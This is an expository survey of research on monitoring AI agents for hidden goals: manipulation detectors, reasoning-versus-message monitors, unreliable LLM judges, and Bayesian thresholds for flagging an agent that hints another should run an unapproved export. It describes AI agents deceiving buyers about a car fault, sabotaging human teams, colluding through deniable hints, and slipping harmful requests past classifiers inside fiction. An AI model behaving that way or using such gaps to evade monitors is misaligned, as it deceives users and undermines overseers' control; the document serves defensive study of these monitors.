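The harness raised success under misleading advice by 36 points, compared with 18 for a prompt warning that the advice might be manipulative. But the harness also lowered success under helpful advice by 17 points. Agents using it therefore did about as well as they would have without any advice, scoring about 4 points lower when the adviser was misleading and about 3 points higher when the adviser was helpful.

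The formula helps explain why. Suppose λ starts at 0.5 and τ is 0.7. A suggestion rated 0.54, the average for helpful advice, raises λ only to 0.57, so an agent that preferred another option ignores the suggestion. The rating would have to be about 0.9 to change the agent's choice. Choosing a listing or a code change takes only one decision, so the adviser has no chance to build trust.

The experiment gives good support for evaluating an action separately from the message that recommends it, but it is weak evidence that the harness can identify an adviser's motives. Separate evaluation may be enough in the export case, because a model that never sees the remark about the client could judge whether running an unapproved export serves the organisation, whatever the sender's reasons.

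### Motives in games and in court

A long record of a sender's messages can reveal much more than any single message, as the earlier calculations showed. *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?* (Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can learn from such a record, using two games from cognitive science. The best models predicted players' actions about as accurately as people did. But their accuracy didn't improve over repeated rounds, and unlike people, they couldn't use what they had seen of a player's motives, such as greed or dislike of risk, to predict the same player's actions in a different game.

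A model can therefore make accurate predictions with a poor understanding of the player. Similarly, a monitor might predict an agent's next routine message well without inferring the agent's goal. This is a reason to have ordinary code keep the running total of evidence, rather than give a language model a long log and rely on it to find the pattern.

Courtrooms provide real conversations in which the speakers' goals are fairly clear, because each witness testifies for one side. For *Strategic Dialogue Assessment*, Zheng, Li and Beaver (2026) collected 3,325 questions and answers from cross-examinations in three American trials, including O. J. Simpson's. Three annotators labelled about 800 turns.

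For each answer, the annotators judged whether it helped the witness's side (worth 1), was neutral (0.5), made no real commitment (−0.5) or did damage (−1). They also marked answers that were irrelevant, unclear or implausible, or that contradicted earlier testimony. From these labels, Zheng and colleagues calculate a Benefit at Turn (BaT) and a Penalty at Turn (PaT). A helpful answer has a benefit of 1 and, if it is also irrelevant, a penalty of 1. Evasiveness partly makes up for a damaging answer, because the witness avoids stating the harmful fact outright. A contradiction adds a penalty based on the benefit the witness has built up so far. The running score is

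NRBaT = Z(total BaT) − Z(total PaT)

where Z puts the two totals on a common scale. Zheng and colleagues admit that the weights are somewhat arbitrary.

In one exchange, a prosecutor asked a defence expert how many courts had refused to accept him as an expert. The witness mentioned one case in which a court had rejected a line of testimony, and began to explain the circumstances. The annotation scheme counts this answer as damaging because it concedes part of the prosecutor's point. One reasoning model first classified it the same way, but after going back and forth over the witness's qualifications, it settled on "beneficial", wrongly treating an attempt to limit the damage as a gain.

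| What was judged | Agreement among annotators | Average agreement between models and annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer helped or hurt | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Benefit at Turn | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Penalty at Turn | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| Running score | 0.83 | 0.27 |

The first row uses Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The other rows use rank correlations. The models were much better at detecting irrelevant or implausible answers, where they agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. But such answers are rare, so a model can score well by seldom marking any. In the export case, a model with these weaknesses might detect that the remark about the client is out of place without identifying whose interests it serves.

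Larger models did better, with agreement on benefits 0.16 higher on average, but reasoning lowered agreement on penalties by 0.10. Newer models may well do better, since those tested were from 2025 or earlier and the largest open ones had about 70 billion parameters. Zheng and colleagues also call this part of their work exploratory. The measures have some support, since BaT and PaT predicted the annotators' judgements of who had won each turn with 74.6% accuracy. But each annotator supplied both the labels and the judgements, so that accuracy partly reflects how consistent each annotator was.

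### Detecting manipulation in dialogue

Other researchers ask a model directly whether a conversation contains manipulation. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) built an early dataset for this, *MentalManip*, from 4,000 film dialogues. They defined mental manipulation as using language to influence or control someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit. Taken literally, this definition covers many honest sales pitches, so annotators had to decide for themselves what counted as manipulation, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.60.

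GPT-4 often flagged manipulation where human reviewers found none. While searching for suitable dialogues, Wang and colleagues checked 1,378 that GPT-4 had flagged and found that 914 were false alarms. In a later test on 899 non-manipulative dialogues, GPT-4 Turbo flagged 312 and Llama-2-13B flagged 879. The models tended to mistake swearing and general nastiness for manipulation.

Film characters also talk differently from real people. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) therefore uses reality shows, in which several people may manipulate one another at once. Gao, Li and colleagues collected 5,000 dialogues from unscripted web videos for *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025). Agreement between their annotators was slightly lower than for the films, with a kappa of 0.52.

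GPT-5 Chat classified 70.9% of the web dialogues correctly, only slightly more than the 70.4% it would have got right by flagging every dialogue as manipulative. The table shows the percentages of manipulative and innocent dialogues that each model flagged, calculated from the results that Gao and colleagues report for their own dataset, MentalManip, and a set of courtroom exchanges.

| Source of dialogues | GPT-5 Chat: manipulative / innocent | Claude Haiku 4.5: manipulative / innocent | Phi-3.5 Mini with special training: manipulative / innocent |
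|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 96 / 80 | 92 / 64 | 86 / 44 |
| Web videos | 95 / 85 | 71 / 57 | 83 / 23 |
| Courtrooms | 46 / 5 | 40 / 1 | 80 / 4 |

GPT-5 Chat flagged nearly all the web dialogues, including the innocent ones, but missed more than half of the manipulation in court. A flag on a web dialogue had a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, so it was almost no evidence of manipulation. In court the ratio was about 9, but that figure is based on only four false alarms. An organisation can't safely assume that its monitor's false-positive rate in one setting will hold in another.

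The small Phi model did better after Gao and colleagues trained it with extra examples and explanations of the labels, both written by a larger model. It then beat much larger models, which suggests that those models lacked training in this particular judgement more than general ability. But Phi trained on dialogues from the same source as each test, so its results don't show that the skill transfers to dialogues from other sources.

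Manipulation is rare in ordinary conversation, so both teams used manipulative-sounding phrases to find many of their dialogues. This probably makes the innocent dialogues harder to recognize as innocent than ordinary messages, which would exaggerate the false-positive rates. On the other hand, Gao and colleagues tested models only on the 3,355 web dialogues on which all the annotators agreed, whereas a monitor would also have to judge messages people disagree about.

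### Disagreement about the right answer

People disagree even more about how manipulative a conversation is. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which studies dialogues with language models that pursue hidden incentives, had two trained annotators rate 17 conversations from 1 to 5. They gave the same rating only 35% of the time, although their ratings tended to rise and fall together (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.61). A language model's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.57. Despite the disagreement about degree, both the model and the annotators could broadly separate conversations in which the speaker had a hidden incentive from those in which it didn't.

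*CogManip* (2026) compares a language model's manipulation scores with human scores on 1,680 dialogues and finds a correlation of 0.46, after adjusting for the annotators' very different scoring habits. This means the two sets of scores share only about 21% of their variation. The paper treats the correlation as strong support for the model's reliability, mainly because one this high would almost never arise by chance. A monitor with this level of agreement could help choose messages for review, but its individual scores would be poor grounds for an accusation.

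Annotators may agree more when they can compare what a speaker says with the speaker's reasoning. For *DECOR* (2026), two experts looked for deception in the written reasoning and responses of DeepSeek-R1. Their agreement on the responses (kappa) was between 0.87 and 0.93 for scenarios about the economy, entertainment and healthcare, but only 0.55 for education. Agreement may also have been higher because deception is easier to define than manipulation.

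*What People Choose Not to Say* (2026) instead bases its labels on outside evidence. A GPT-based system uses source evidence for each conversation to label how speakers manipulate information. As a check, two graduate students independently labelled 100 samples using the same evidence. As the paper acknowledges, this tests whether others would reproduce the labels with the full evidence, but a monitor's designers also need to know whether people could reach them from the clip alone, which it does not test.

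### Comparing an agent's reasoning with its messages

Some monitors can read the reasoning an agent writes before it sends a message. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026) tested one in negotiations over a used car. The seller, a language model, was offering a 2016 Nissan Altima for $12,600. Its instructions were not to reveal that the transmission was failing, a fault that could cost about $6,000 to repair within six months. The monitor, a small model called Qwen3.5 2B, compared each of the seller's messages with the reasoning behind it and warned the buyer when they conflicted.

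In one example, the seller acknowledged in its reasoning that a shudder was "temporarily masked and not documented", but claimed in its message that the car ran perfectly. To a content-based monitor, the message would have looked like an ordinary sales claim.

Coffey and colleagues checked 60 of the alerts by hand and judged 50 (83%) correct. The share correct was 90% for the sellers Qwen 235B and 95% for Kimi K2.6, but only 65% for the smallest seller, which sometimes mixed up its role. The researchers didn't measure how many deceptive messages the monitor missed. Larger sellers triggered fewer alerts, possibly because their reasoning was too long or subtle for the small monitor.

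The design also cannot measure the false-positive rate, because every seller had instructions to hide the fault. Ten of the 60 alerts were wrong even though nearly any suspicion had some basis. The proportion of wrong alerts would probably be much higher if most sellers were honest.

The alerts changed what buyers did. When Qwen 27B bought from Qwen 235B, it walked away from about 8% of negotiations without the monitor and 41% with it. Telling the seller about the monitor raised the walk-away rate to 56%, but the number of alerts rose only from 103 to 109 per 100 negotiations. The experiment had no condition with randomly timed alerts, so some buyers may have reacted to the mere presence of an alert. Other buyers accepted bad deals even after a correct alert.

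In the export case, the sender's reasoning could reveal a motive that is unclear from its message. If the reasoning contains "the approver will refuse, so I need the other agent to act first", the innocent reading becomes hard to defend. But an organisation may not have access to an outside agent's reasoning, and an agent may not write down its real motive. The monitor would then have to rely on the message and whatever else the organisation knows.

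### Errors in the judge

Researchers often use one language model to grade the behaviour of another, so an unreliable judge could make a poor monitor look good. Reynolds (2026) examined this problem in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, using 18 test items. The right response to each item depends on how the model interprets language, such as whether a command is an instruction to follow or only a quotation. Three small open models produced 54 outputs, which Reynolds labelled for success, policy compliance, safety risk and other properties.

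A language model then judged the same outputs, with each item's expected behaviour in its prompt. It identified none of the 11 outputs that Reynolds had labelled as safety risks and only three of the seven that broke policy. Its agreement on safety risk was still 72% because most outputs carried no risk, but answering "no risk" every time would have scored 80%.

The original judge had also graded 18 of its own outputs, so Reynolds repeated the test with two other models as judges, both with and without the expected behaviour. In the best result, a judge that saw the expected behaviour found six of the seven policy violations, but the same judge found only three without it. None of the judges reliably recognised when a model had done only part of its task, and the one with the highest overall accuracy on task success almost never used the "partial" label. A simple rule-based check gave high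 priority to 11 outputs, including all seven policy violations.

This is a very small pilot. Each item appears three times, so the 54 outputs aren't independent, and Reynolds alone wrote the items, the expected behaviour and the human labels. Even if the 11 risky outputs were independent, a judge that catches nearly a quarter of such cases could plausibly miss all of them. We can't estimate from these results how often a strong current judge would fail, but they do show why anyone testing a monitor should report its performance on the rare, harmful cases separately.

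A single label can hide a problem in a message. In one output, a model refused to reveal a protected string, then repeated the string while explaining its refusal. Similarly, an agent could write "I'm not asking you to skip the approval, but the client can't wait", and a judge that recorded only the disclaimer would miss the pressure.

### What would show that success transfers to real messages

So far, good results in controlled tests have not carried over reliably to real messages, and the studies don't establish why. The YouTube advertisements differ from the credit card stories in length, subject, how much the incentives vary, and whether the text states them. A model could fail on the advertisements because it doesn't identify the incentive or because it gives the incentive too little weight.

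Researchers could separate these explanations by taking a long, realistic message, adding a sentence that states what the speaker will earn, and varying only the amount. If the model's trust fell as the amount rose, it could use an incentive in a realistic message once someone pointed it out, and the main problem would be finding the incentive. An organisation could address that by giving the monitor a record of each agent's incentives. If the model's trust didn't change, the record wouldn't help much, and ordinary code should weigh the incentives instead.

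The next step would be to test messages from working agents without asking annotators to guess their motives. Researchers could randomly assign agents to be scored either on all the exports they deliver or only on those delivered with approval, then give them all the same tasks in a test environment. An agent may not pursue a high score, so the researchers would also need to record whether it bypassed approval when it had the chance. They could then check whether how suspicious the monitor rated each agent before that point predicted what the agent did.

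The monitor should keep the same prompt and threshold when it moves from exports to invoices or job references, because GPT-5 Chat's results show how much its errors can change with the setting. If the monitor still gave higher scores to agents that went on to bypass approvals than to those that didn't, that would be good evidence of transfer. If it succeeded only when it also had the agents' scores or reasoning, the organisation would know which information its monitor needs.

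## When an inferred goal is strong enough evidence to act on

A monitor that has inferred a goal still has to decide what to do about the message. If it ignores the export message, the files may go out without approval. If it blocks the message, it may hold up an agent that was only reporting a delay. How sure it needs to be depends on how much harm each mistake would do. The more often innocent senders write the same thing, the less sure it can be.

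### Vague messages in front of an observer

If hints protect speakers from punishment, people should speak more vaguely when someone who can punish them is watching. *What happens in vagueness* (2025) tested this in two experiments with an economic game. A "schemer" and an "accomplice" could coordinate to take money from a third player, the "mark", and sometimes a "cop" was watching. In the first experiment, schemers were more likely to send a vague message, "Some things are better left unsaid", when the cop was watching, and this message usually recruited the accomplice. In the second, schemers wrote their own messages, which were again vaguer when the cop was watching and again effective at recruiting accomplices.

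The game probably made these hints easier to understand than most hints at work. The players presumably knew that a theft was possible, and someone with nothing to hide has little reason to say that some things are better left unsaid. Even so, *Who Else Is In?* (2026) reports that a hint from one AI agent can be enough to recruit a partner, while an agent watching for collusion tends to hold back because the message is deniable.

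Vagueness also helps people who want to mislead others without lying. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2025) reports an experiment in which senders learned the chance of drawing a red ball from a box and a receiver had to guess it. Each sender prepared one message with a number ("66 percent") and one in words ("It is probable"), then chose which to send. Senders chose words 14% of the time when they earned more for accurate guesses by the receiver, and 25 percentage points more often when they earned more for high guesses or for low guesses, whatever the truth.

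In a second, more realistic experiment, 145 academic researchers described the results of published papers to 66 government policymakers. The researchers chose words 13% of the time when they wanted the policymakers to be accurate, and 29 points more often when they earned more for making an effect seem large. The policymakers' estimates were 22% higher in the second case, though the sample was small and the result only just reached statistical significance.

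Thaler and colleagues think words appeal to these senders because words allow plausible deniability. A sender who knows the true chance is 57% would be lying to say "66 percent" but could defend saying "probable". To test whether imprecision was the attraction, they offered other senders a choice between a number and a range, such as "between 55 and 65 percent". An incentive to persuade made these senders choose the range 30 percentage points more often. In the version with words, 28% of responses came from senders who slanted their wording but kept their number honest, while only 2% came from senders who did the opposite.

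In both experiments, senders with an incentive to persuade were roughly three times as likely to use words instead of numbers as senders with an incentive to inform. A likelihood ratio of about three is modest evidence of a wish to persuade. The ratio is probably lower in ordinary messages, because people and agents at work are often vague when they don't know the details, whereas senders who wanted to inform in these experiments could easily give a number.

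### What a safety classifier misses and wrongly flags

Organisations already use automated classifiers to label messages as safe or unsafe. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) built a small classifier that did nearly as well as much larger models. It averaged an F1 score of 87.7 on five sets of prompts, compared with 89.4 for the best of six other models. F1 is scored out of 100 and falls with both missed harm and false alarms. The researchers then read a sample of the classifier's mistakes.

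GLiGuard missed some requests that implied harm without obviously harmful words, and some harmful requests embedded in long pieces of fiction. It also flagged harmless messages that used violent or criminal language figuratively. In both cases it seems to have relied too much on individual words. A classifier like this would probably pass the export message, which contains no alarming words, but might flag a colleague's complaint that "the deadline was murder." Larger models can make a related mistake, the "malintent attribution" that Arai and Ren found, when they interpret an offer of help as hostile.

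Some other errors occurred because GLiGuard judged each prompt without the conversation it came from, which can determine whether a short reply is harmful. Zaratiana and colleagues also disputed many of the labels, including some that marked ordinary figures of speech as unsafe. They didn't count the mistakes of each type, so their analysis is better evidence of how such a classifier fails than of how often it does.

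Making a classifier flag prompts more readily can reduce the number of harmful prompts it misses but increase false alarms. GLiGuard labels a prompt unsafe if either a general safety check or a check for particular kinds of harm flags it. Adding the second check raised its score by 4.3 and 3.2 points on two benchmarks with many clearly harmful prompts, but lowered it by 4 points on another, where extra checks tended to produce more false alarms on borderline prompts.

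### When few senders have the goal

To see what a single message is worth, suppose that one message in 1,000 comes from a sender who wants an approval skipped. Give the export remark a likelihood ratio of 2, as it had when asking openly carried a risk of exposure. Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the message = odds before × likelihood ratio = (1 ÷ 999) × 2 = 2 ÷ 999

The probability is therefore 2 ÷ (2 + 999), or 0.2%. That is double the probability before the remark, but 998 out of 1,000 senders in this position would still be innocent.

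Now take a monitor with much stronger evidence, which catches 60% of the bad messages and flags 5% of the innocent ones. In a million messages, 1,000 are bad and the monitor catches 600 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 999,000, which is 49,950 messages. The share of its flags that are right is

600 ÷ (600 + 49,950) = 1.2%

A flag from this monitor is fairly good evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 12, but there are about 83 false alarms for every correct flag. Even if the monitor caught every bad message, only 2% of its flags would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct while it still caught 60% of bad messages, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.06%.

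Tests of real detectors also show that most alerts can be false when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined programs meant to detect when an attacker has taken over an AI agent. One of them, LR-C, gave a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen non-attack about 88% of the time. But when 2% of cases were attacks and the threshold was meant to catch 80% of them, only 7.6% of its alerts were right. If one case in 1,000 were an attack, the figure would be 0.4%.

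The share of correct alerts also depends on the kind of innocent case. With attacks still at 2%, 11.7% of LR-C's alerts were right when all the other cases were ordinary, but only 3.9% when all were hard to tell from attacks. A monitor tested on routine status reports could therefore do much worse in a department where people often chase late approvals. One detector in the main comparison, which used a standard method of weighting words by how distinctive they are, was right in more than half of its alerts at the 2% rate. A simple method can evidently work when attacks contain distinctive words, but a sender who is hinting would try to avoid them.

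*Unknown Unknowns* (2026) studied language models as judges of hidden intentions in other models' answers. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the share of flags that were correct fell sharply when only 5% of answers had a hidden intention. When judges weren't told which kind of intention to look for, most of them produced mainly false alarms when hidden intentions were rare, and still missed many real cases. This is discouraging for designers who want a monitor to find goals they haven't thought of.

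### Ten messages from the same sender

Evidence from several messages can overcome a low base rate. Suppose that one sender in 1,000 has the suspected goal, and that a particular sender makes ten remarks, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. If the remarks are independent, we can multiply their ratios to get 2^10, or 1,024. The probability that this sender has the goal is then

1,024 ÷ (1,024 + 999) = 51%

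Remarks are independent here if, once we know whether the sender has the goal, seeing one remark doesn't help us predict the next. Messages from one sender are rarely independent in this sense. An agent may have instructions to give a reason for every request, it may reuse a template, or a single client may have been waiting all week. Any of these could produce ten similar remarks from a sender without the goal.

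The effect can be large enough to reverse the conclusion. Suppose that senders with the goal make the remark two-thirds of the time, independently in each message. Innocent senders make it one-third of the time on average, so a single remark is still twice as probable from a sender with the goal. But suppose also that one innocent sender in ten has instructions to mention the client in every message, while the others mention it about a quarter of the time. The chance of ten remarks in a row is then about 1.7% for a sender with the goal and 10% for an innocent one. Because the run is nearly six times as probable from an innocent sender, the monitor should assign the goal a lower probability than it did before reading any messages.

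The monitor is also likely to repeat its mistakes, since a language model that misreads a stock phrase once will probably keep misreading it. It is safer to estimate how often innocent senders produce the whole sequence, and to give more weight to remarks made in unrelated situations. A sender that mentions waiting clients in messages about exports, invoices and job references, always when an approval is outstanding, gives the monitor stronger evidence than one that repeats a line about the same export.

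### Weighing false alarms against misses

A probability of 51% isn't necessarily high enough to act on, and one of 0.2% isn't necessarily too low. Let p be the probability that the sender has the goal, F the cost of acting against an innocent sender, and M the cost of failing to act against a sender with the goal. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because it is a mistake only if the sender is innocent. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. The monitor should act when doing nothing would cost more:

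p × M > (1 − p) × F

Rearranging this gives the rule

p > F ÷ (F + M)

Suppose a miss causes a loss of 1,000, in any units the organisation chooses. Asking a person to review an innocent sender's message causes a loss of 1, so the threshold for review is 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1%. Blocking an innocent sender's message causes a loss of 100, so the threshold for blocking is 100 ÷ 1,100, or about 9.1%. The table compares each action with doing nothing.

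| Evidence | Probability of the goal | Review (cost 1) | Block (cost 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One remark with a ratio of 2 | 0.2% | Yes | No |
| One flag from the monitor above | 1.2% | Yes | No |
| Seven independent remarks | 11% | Yes | Yes |
| Ten independent remarks | 51% | Yes | Yes |

The rule also fits the two police officers' different thresholds. For the monitor, the rule means the same inference can justify a review but not a block.

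The table's answer for a single remark is sensitive to the assumed base rate and to M. With these costs, the threshold for a review is almost equal to the base rate, so any evidence against the sender is enough to justify one. If the base rate were one in 10,000, the remark would raise the probability only to 0.02%, and a review wouldn't be worthwhile. M is the cost of ignoring a sender that has the goal, whether or not its hint would have worked. If receivers ran the export in response to only a quarter of such hints, M would fall to 250 and the threshold for a review would rise to 0.4%.

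Doctors face a similar choice between treating a patient, withholding treatment and ordering another test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without further testing above the upper one, and test first in between.

Here, the test is a review. Suppose a review carries a loss of 1 whatever it finds and catches half of the senders with the goal. The monitor should then do nothing when the probability of the goal is below 0.2%, request a review between 0.2% and 16.5%, and block the message above that. If reviews never made mistakes, the monitor should request one for every message between 0.1% and 99%. So the better and faster an organisation's reviewers are, the less often its monitor should block messages by itself.

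F is hard to measure because it depends on who has to deal with the alarm. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), on finding unapproved AI agents on company computers, notes that a false positive takes a security analyst a few minutes to handle. A notice that an employee has to acknowledge interrupts someone who did nothing wrong, and a detector that did this whenever a programmer built software would lose its users' trust within a day. F probably also rises with the number of false alarms, because people who have seen hundreds stop reading them carefully. On the figures above, reviewing 50,550 flags to find 600 bad messages would be well worthwhile, but only if the reviewers kept paying attention.

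Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, applies much the same reasoning to requests from strangers. Anthropic asks Claude to imagine 1,000 people sending the same message and to choose the best response to all of them. Claude should decline some very dangerous tasks even if only one sender in 1,000, or one in a million, could use them to harm others. It can help with other tasks even if most senders mean harm, because the harm would be small or the benefit to everyone else would be large. Declining at one in a million means treating a miss as at least a million times as bad as a false alarm. Anthropic also considers that assuming malice insults the people who asked for good reasons, a harm that a security team might overlook.

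### Known incentives

A monitor may be able to learn what a sender stands to gain. Suppose an operator scores some agents on exports delivered, and one in 100 of these agents wants approvals skipped, rather than one in 1,000. The same remark, with a ratio of 2, now gives a probability of about 2%. This makes a stronger case for a review but is still well below the 9.1% needed for a block.

However, an agent scored on deliveries also has more reason to chase approvals honestly. If honest agents with this incentive often mention waiting clients, the remark's likelihood ratio falls towards 1, and the monitor shouldn't reuse a ratio measured on agents without the incentive. It also shouldn't count the incentive twice, once in the base rate and again in a language model's judgement that the message sounds self-interested.

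Telling human reviewers about the incentive may not be enough. In the experiment with the coloured balls, Thaler and colleagues told half of the receivers what their sender stood to gain. These receivers may have adjusted slightly when the message was a number, but they showed no sign of adjusting when it was in words. A receiver who knew that the sender wanted a high guess would have done better to lower a guess based on words by about 16 percentage points. Ordinary code could apply this correction more consistently, provided someone had measured how large it should be.

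Innocent senders attract suspicion because of a decision somebody else made. In the example, 98 of every 100 reviews of these agents would involve an innocent one, and an operator's choice of scoring would have made them ten times as likely as other agents to be under suspicion from the start. For software agents, this mostly delays the people who depend on them. Human employees might also have to disclose bonuses or personal interests to whoever runs the monitor. Counting only approved exports in the score would avoid much of this and also remove the incentive.

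### Later actions

An agent's actions can reveal more than its messages, as the maze studies found when they combined words with movements. In *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs*, Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026) tested whether a language model could recognise a saboteur that sent no messages. They used records of 25 teams, each with three people and an AI assistant, playing 25 rounds of a trivia game. The assistant only suggested answers. It was helpful for the first 10 rounds and tried to harm the team over the last 15, although it still behaved well in some of those to keep the players' trust.

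OpenAI's o3, the best observer, correctly judged whether an assistant was malicious 82% of the time when it could examine ten rounds, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4.1 scored 81%, but GPT-4o did no better than chance. When the models saw only one round at a time, they called every round harmless. After Musaffar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini on 50 examples, it flagged every malicious round but also 17.8% of the harmless ones. When the researchers waited for three flagged rounds before calling an assistant malicious, accuracy was about 78%.

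A flag on a single round therefore had a likelihood ratio of 5.6. That is stronger evidence than the export remark, but if the base rate of sabotage were one in 1,000, a flag would raise its probability only to about 0.6%. Half of the samples in the ten-round test were malicious, so its 82% accuracy doesn't show how many alarms would be false in an organisation where sabotage is rare.

Besides the assistant's actions, the observers could read the players' chat, in which someone may well have complained about the assistant. They may also have seen the correct answers. The paper describes withholding them, but the instructions in its appendix list the correct option among the data for each round. An observer with the answers could have counted the assistant's mistakes, which is much easier than inferring intent from behaviour.

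Even a complete record of actions may not distinguish a guilty agent from an innocent one. *Detecting Shadow AI* gives the example of an AI agent and a "behavioural twin" that run the same script, make the same pattern of connections, and differ only in which remote service they connect to. A rule based only on behaviour has to flag both or neither, so the paper's detector also checks the service's address. Similarly, an export looks the same whether or not it has approval, so the monitor has to look up the approval record.

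If the receiver runs an unapproved export, that is very strong evidence that someone broke the rule, but weaker evidence about the sender's goal, because the receiver may have misunderstood an honest status report. The sender's reaction could help clarify its goal. A sender that wanted to wait for approval should object when it learns that the files have gone, while one that wanted the approval skipped has reason to keep quiet. However, silence would wrongly count against an innocent sender that never noticed the export.

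Waiting for actions spares innocent senders from accusations based on their wording. But the organisation has to record much of everyone's behaviour, most of it innocent, and may learn of the goal only after the damage is done. Waiting makes sense for an export that someone can recall, but much less for one that reveals confidential files.

### Asking for a plain statement

The receiver can also reply with a question, such as "Do you want me to run this before it's approved?" An innocent sender answers no and loses a few seconds. A sender that wants to skip approval must either say so openly, which puts the request on record, or answer no, which clearly tells the receiver to wait. Answering no doesn't prove the sender innocent, but it removes most of the danger from the hint.

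Asking for precision may also make some speakers more honest. When Thaler and colleagues gave people an incentive to persuade, about half of them noticeably slanted their words in the direction the incentive favored, but only about a quarter slanted their numbers. A direct question should get an honest answer from people who are willing to mislead but not to lie, though it won't stop those willing to lie outright. AI agents may be more or less willing to lie than the people in this experiment.

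If a question harms an innocent sender by 0.1 on the same scale as before, the threshold for asking is about 0.01%, well below the base rate of 0.1%. The receiver should then ask unless the message is strong evidence of innocence, and a monitor adds little. It would be simpler for the organisation to require every message about an unapproved export to state whether the receiver should wait. No sender would be accused of anything, because the requirement would apply to everyone.

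A requirement to ask before acting on an inferred goal would become a nuisance if applied too widely. Anthropic says Claude is annoying and less useful when it asks more clarifying questions than necessary on simple tasks. The delay also depends on who has to answer. Two AI agents can resolve a question almost instantly, but a question sent to a person at midnight could hold up an urgent and fully approved job until morning.

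Some evidence suggests that forbidding vague language altogether would do harm. Wood (2022), in *Communication-Enhancing Vagueness*, studied a game in which senders had a reason to mislead receivers. Senders were more accurate overall, and receivers trusted them more, when senders could use vague messages as well as precise ones than when they could use only precise ones. Thaler and colleagues found almost the opposite: receivers' guesses were further from the truth when the message was in words. The games differ too much for either result to refute the other, but together they are a reason to ask for a plain statement in addition to a sender's usual wording. In a University of Warwick briefing on their experiments, Thaler and colleagues similarly suggest that research reports could give a number alongside each verbal description. The sender of the export message could still mention the waiting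 client, as long as it also wrote "Please wait for the approval" or openly asked the receiver not to wait.
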